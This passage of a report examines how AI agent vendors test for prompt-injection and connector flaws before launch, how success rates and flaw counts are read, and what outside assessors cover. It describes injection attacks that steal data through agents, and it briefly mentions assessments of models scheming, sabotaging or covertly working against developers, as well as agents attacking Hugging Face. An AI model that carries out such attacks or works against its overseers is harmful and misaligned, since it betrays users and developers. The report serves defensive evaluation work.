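That leaves about 10 flaws unfound. The estimate is still very uncertain because there were only four shared flaws. A standard 95% interval for the total runs up to about 41, and the total can't be below the 18 already found, so the share found could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. A vendor that announced "60%" from this test without the interval would be overstating its certainty.

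### When the estimate works

Both teams must test the same build. If the vendor fixes the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the second team can't find them, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises even though the product has improved. Adding features between the tests also raises the estimate, because the second team can find flaws that didn't exist when the first team tested.

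The teams must also be independent, meaning that if one team finds a flaw, the other is no more or less likely to find it. Two teams with the same checklist will find and miss many of the same flaws, which makes the estimated total number of flaws too low. Using one AI model for both searches creates a similar problem. Cloudflare, which uses AI to scan its own code, warns that a single model tends to examine code "through the exact same lens".

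*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the same kind of estimate by counting an AI agent's actions from incomplete logs when the true total was known. With two logs that had lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. When the estimate also used the final state of the system, which is a different kind of record, the interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs.

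Teams can also differ too much. If one team checks only login code and the other tries only prompt injection, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimated total number of flaws will be far too high. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) notes that bug bounties, hired testers and internal engineers each tend to find certain kinds of flaw. Giving both teams the same scope and making separate estimates for ordinary errors and prompt injections would help.

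Even two well-matched teams will usually underestimate the total number of flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as if few remain.

Someone then has to decide which findings match. If the teams describe one shared flaw so differently that nobody notices it is the same flaw, the overlap drops from 4 to 3 and the simple estimate rises from 30 to 40. Ecologists have the same trouble with genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which inflates the population estimate. Prompt injections are especially hard to match because the same attack can be worded in many ways.

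### Why lists from before and after launch don't work

The estimate comes out too high if the first team is a vendor's internal testers and the second is everyone who attacks the released product. A competent vendor fixes what its testers find, so outsiders can't find those flaws again. With 20 flaws on each list and none in common, the simple formula divides by zero and Chapman's version gives 440 flaws in total. If the vendor had left four flaws unfixed and outsiders had found them again, the estimate would drop to about 87, and the product would appear safer because the vendor had repaired less.

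Estimates based on how often different people find the same flaw after release have a similar weakness. Atefi and colleagues found that between 4% and 12% of browser flaws were reported again by someone else, depending on the browser and release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Such small overlaps could mean that a great many flaws remain, or that vendors fixed the flaws before a second person had time to find them. Some flaws, like the loose command check in Gemini CLI, are also far easier to find than these averages suggest.

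According to *SoK*, it is still an open question whether flaws eventually run out as people find them. If they don't, the share found before launch, out of all flaws found so far, will keep falling for as long as people keep looking.

### What vendors would have to publish

Measuring the share of flaws found before launch would require records that only the vendor has. The vendor could publish these records without attack details and include flaws that are still unfixed only in the totals.

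| Information | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Flaws found before launch, with dates and whether each was fixed by launch | Includes silent fixes and shows which known flaws shipped |
| Flaws found since launch, including internal finds, closed reports and bounties without CVEs | Prevents the share from being too high |
| Whether each faulty component was already there at launch | Separates what testers missed from later errors |
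| The rule for counting two findings as one | Makes products comparable |
| The number of testers and the time they spent, before and after launch | Shows how much of the difference comes from effort |
| Results from two independent teams on the release build | Allows an estimate of the flaws nobody found |

The vendor should update the totals on fixed days, such as 30, 90 and 365 days after first public access. Exact discovery dates matter because the year alone often isn't enough to tell whether a flaw was found before or after launch. Most records in the MCP dataset had only the year.

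Publishing only the share of flaws found before launch could discourage vendors from looking for flaws after release, because each one they find lowers the share. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection in Atlas, the discovery lowered Atlas's share but led to better protection for its users. This is the main reason to publish the amount of testing next to the results.

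Someone outside the vendor would also need to check the records, because otherwise the vendor decides which reports count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would grade jailbreak reports and publish how common and severe the jailbreaks are and how long each model's vendor takes to fix them. A similar organization could do the same for integration flaws if it also recorded when each flaw was found and when the product launched.

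A vendor that isn't ready to publish all of this could start with the two-team test. It would give two independent teams the same release build, then publish how many flaws each team found and how many both teams found.

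## Judging a claim that a product was tested before launch

Few vendors publish records like those, so a customer usually has only a sentence or two to judge. Perplexity's security lead, for example, said an audit of Comet had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Such a statement can be true but omit which version the testers attacked and whether anyone checked the fixes.

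### Seven questions for the vendor

The order matters, because a good method can't make up for testing the wrong version or the wrong part of the product.

1. Did the testers have the version that shipped? A good answer names the build, dates the test and lists what changed before launch. In a reply printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots of an unfinished model) and also the final launch candidates. A statement that mentions only early checkpoints leaves open whether the result still held at launch.

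2. Did they attack the model alone, or the whole product with its connectors? A good answer lists the connectors, their permissions and the safeguards in force. Outside testing may not involve integrations at all. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the firm assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. A customer who read only that "outside experts tested the model" might assume that somebody had tried to steal mail through it.

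3. Did they run a fixed list of attacks, or could they adapt? A fixed list lets a vendor compare versions, but developers can train a model until it passes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored perfectly on OpenAI's known connector attacks, while an automated attacker looking for new ones succeeded 3.77% of the time. A good answer reports both kinds of test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company makes a similar distinction between static tests and adversarial auditing and acknowledges that each falls short somewhere.

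4. How many attempts did they make? A good answer gives the number of scenarios, the attempts at each one, and the result for the worst scenario as well as the average.

5. Did anyone retest the fixes? The retest should use the release build, and the testers should be free to write new attacks. Perplexity's first repair after Comet's launch lasted one day before Brave found it incomplete.

6. Could outside testers publish? A good contract lets them publish after a fixed delay without needing the vendor's approval, and say what they were unable to test. They should also describe their method well enough for others to repeat it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about Anthropic's outside evaluators, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026): expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

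7. Which failures did the vendor know about at launch? A good answer covers unfixed weaknesses, reports the vendor closed as out of scope, and reports about older products that share code with the new one. A general warning about prompt injection doesn't answer this question.

A vendor may have a good reason to withhold some details, particularly about flaws it hasn't fixed. It can still state the number of open flaws and their possible consequences. The answers to the other six questions would help an attacker very little.

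### Reading an attack success rate

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, for 100 attempts. The table shows the results for that rate and for OpenAI's figures for two GPT-6 models.

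| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.20% (GPT-6 Luna) | 35% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can easily send 1,000 emails, whether to one person or to 1,000 people. Even at Astra's rate, at least one would probably succeed if the attempts were independent and as good as OpenAI's.

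Real attempts aren't independent. A capable attacker, such as the automated one OpenAI built for Atlas, learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to work and the formula gives too low a figure. If an attacker instead keeps sending a message that the model reliably recognizes, 100 copies may do no better than one, and the formula gives too high a figure.

The figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 show how large the error can be. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. At that rate, the formula gives 79% after eight attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. A vendor should therefore publish the measured result after many attempts, because customers can't calculate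 it reliably from the single-attempt rate.

An average over scenarios can also hide the one that matters most. Suppose a vendor tests ten scenarios. Attacks never work in nine of them and work 10% of the time in the tenth, so the average is 1%. The chance of success in 100 attempts then depends on how the attacker spends them:

| How the attacker uses 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
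|---|---|
| All on one scenario chosen at random | 10% |
| Ten on each scenario | 65% |
| All on the weak scenario | Over 99.9% |

In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, the model resisted between 67% and 99.5% of attacks, depending on the test. An attacker who wanted private data would care about the 67%, because an attacker who finds the weak scenario will keep using it.

A success rate of zero needs similar care. When Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code's auto mode, all 720 of its attack attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, that result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, the test effectively produced 72 results, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the test left out, such as the one Rehberger published soon afterwards.

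### Three published claims

The table applies the seven questions to Perplexity's statement about Comet, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's claim about Claude in Chrome. When Anthropic declared the browser extension generally available on 26 August 2026, it reported that its newest protections had stopped every attack in a set from professional red teamers when the extension ran on Claude Opus 5.

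| Question | Comet | ChatGPT agent | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version that shipped? | Unclear, since the audit came 70 to 99 days before launch | Probably, since the scores came out with the product | Apparently, since the test used the August 2026 protections |
| Whole product? | Yes, the browser assistant with a logged-in Gmail account | No, the injection scores cover the model alone | Partly: the model and its safeguards, but not flaws in the extension's code |
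| Attackers who adapt? | Yes, human testers developed the attacks | Unclear for the scores, which come from internal datasets | Skilled attackers, but unclear whether they adapted to the August protections |
| How many attempts? | Five attacks worked, out of an unknown number | Percentages only, from 67% to 99.5% resisted | Percentages only, 0% success with Opus 5 and 0.3% with Fable 5 |
| Fixes retested? | Trail of Bits describes no retest | Unclear, since the comparison is with Operator | Yes for the injection defenses, but no confirmed fix for the forged click |
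| Could outsiders publish? | Yes, and Trail of Bits did so after launch | OpenAI withheld the outside security testers' details | Independent finders did, while Anthropic reported the red teamers' results itself |
| Failures known at launch? | None named | Yes, including the 67% score | The announcement omits LayerX's and Manifold's reports |

Perplexity's claim is strongest on the method, because skilled people attacked the assistant in conditions close to a customer's, and weakest on the repairs. Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, 226 days after Comet opened, so early customers couldn't have read it. On 22 October 2025, 20 days after the browser opened to everyone, Perplexity's security team described prompt injection as an unsolved problem, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The claim about closed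 gaps would be easier to interpret if it included that admission.

OpenAI's card reports failures the most openly, although its figures cover only the model. It is worth reading directly because summaries can omit important details. For example, AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* names only one outside tester, SecureBio, which worked on biological risks. It doesn't mention that several outside organizations had tried to steal data through the agent. The entry also lists GPT-5.1 among the models then available in the product, so the July 2025 scores no longer described what every customer was using.

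Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate of the three, 0%, and a customer could easily read too much into it. Someone who relied on that figure would have had no reason to ask about the forged click, which exploited the extension's code.

### When to release an agent that can still fail

A vendor that answers all seven questions honestly still has a decision to make, because some attacks will still work. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It argues that continuous testing and fast fixes can keep reducing the risk while people use the product.

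A company that waited for a complete solution might never release an agent. After release, OpenAI can also see which techniques real attackers use and add them to its automated search for new ones. It hopes that its computing power and knowledge of its own defenses will keep that search ahead of outsiders. Each round of attacks and fixes should make the next successful attack harder.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day, and GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. A vendor can also run much of the automated search for flaws before launch. But ShadowLeak stayed open for about seven weeks after Radware reported it, and Perplexity's first repair of Comet was incomplete.

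Brave's Chaikin and Sahib write that browser vendors "must implement robust defenses against these attacks before deploying" powerful agents. Their best argument is that a single failure can do a lot of damage. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent with the user's logins can carry data between them. A comment on a discussion site could then lead the agent to access a bank account or a company's internal systems. In a follow-up that Willison quotes, Brave calls the problem "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

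The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a harder line in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), where he argues that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants". In his view, language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and nobody can block the endless variety of injections as a class without new fundamental science. If "robust" in Brave's condition meant secure against every injection, no vendor could meet it today.

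Brave lists more modest defenses. It says a browser should keep the user's request separate from page text, check the model's proposed actions against that request, ask the user before sensitive steps, and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. A vendor can build all of these before launch, although the first two will sometimes fail. Brave had a commercial interest in criticizing Comet, a competing browser, but the same standard would apply to Brave's own product.

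The launch-week flaws support Brave's position, especially those that researchers had already reported in older products. Before release, Anthropic could have blocked the route for stealing files through Cowork by adding the restriction Rehberger had suggested. The recent test results weaken the most pessimistic reading of Schneier's argument, because models have become much harder to mislead since he wrote it in November 2025. They don't refute his argument, however, because attackers with 15 tries per scenario still succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases.

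A third option is to release the agent early with fewer permissions. Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent only the access its main function needs, then checking what it can actually reach. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, interviewed in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, says testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem, and wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. By contrast, Comet runs with all the browser's cookies, session tokens and credentials, according to United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*. These may include administrator access to cloud services, and auditors would attribute whatever Comet did to the employee.

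This approach is attractive because a permission limit still works after an attack has fooled the model. An agent that isn't logged in to a mailbox can't leak its contents, however persuasive the attack. A tester can also check such a limit much more conclusively than they can check a model's resistance to every possible wording. The vendor can add permissions one at a time as the evidence improves.

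OpenAI has adopted part of the minimal-permissions approach. It switched off memory when it launched ChatGPT agent, and it advises people to use Atlas logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts. The remaining disagreement is largely about defaults. OpenAI leaves much of the choice to users, whereas a product built on minimal permissions would start logged out and ask for access to each account when a task required it.

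Narrow permissions can make a product less useful, and they don't always stay narrow. An assistant can't answer mail it isn't allowed to read, and answering mail may be why someone bought it. Connectors gain tools after review, and users turn off approval prompts that interrupt them. A restriction can also leave another way for data to leak, as when Atlassian's Rovo leaked data through a different tool after an administrator had switched off web search.

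A vendor can combine all three approaches for many tasks. Summarizing a public web page, for example, needs no access to a mailbox. The hard cases are agents that need private data, outside content and a way to send messages. Removing any of these would disable the product, so the vendor must decide whether the remaining failure rate is low enough for release. Neither OpenAI nor Brave names a rate at which it would release or hold back such an agent.

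Evidence of real harm would help settle this, but there is little of it. Salt Security and Radware saw no sign that criminals had used the flaws they found. This supports releasing early, but only weakly, because attackers may wait until a product has more users, and customers may not notice a leak.

### What the embedded assessors cover

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside assessors to work inside their companies. Either company could cite these arrangements in a future launch post as evidence of testing, but none of the assignments announced so far is specifically a security test of a connector or agent product.

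Anthropic published its first announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), on 18 September. The company added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Company | Announced or published subject |
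|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red teaming of models, alignment and model safeguards |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, including one on the speed of AI research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models, especially during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in a large training run, and the monitoring of models |
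| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Accenture's assignment comes closest, because "model safeguards" could include defenses against prompt injection and Anthropic expects Accenture to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. The two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so the work may well expand. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the initial focus at OpenAI is on models "during training and internal use", which is before customers use the product.

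Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, much earlier in development. Integration flaws instead call for testing late in development, because many of them lie in code around the model or appear only when two tools work together. Apollo also argues that risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model, and this applies equally well to connectors.

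The agreements also show how much the right to publish can vary. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Critics still consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

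Some of the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* could also work for a connector audit. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a similar rule would keep a connector's flaws secret until release. But Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If a connector's testers reported the same about access to builds, accounts and permissions, customers could see what the test left out without relying on the vendor's description.
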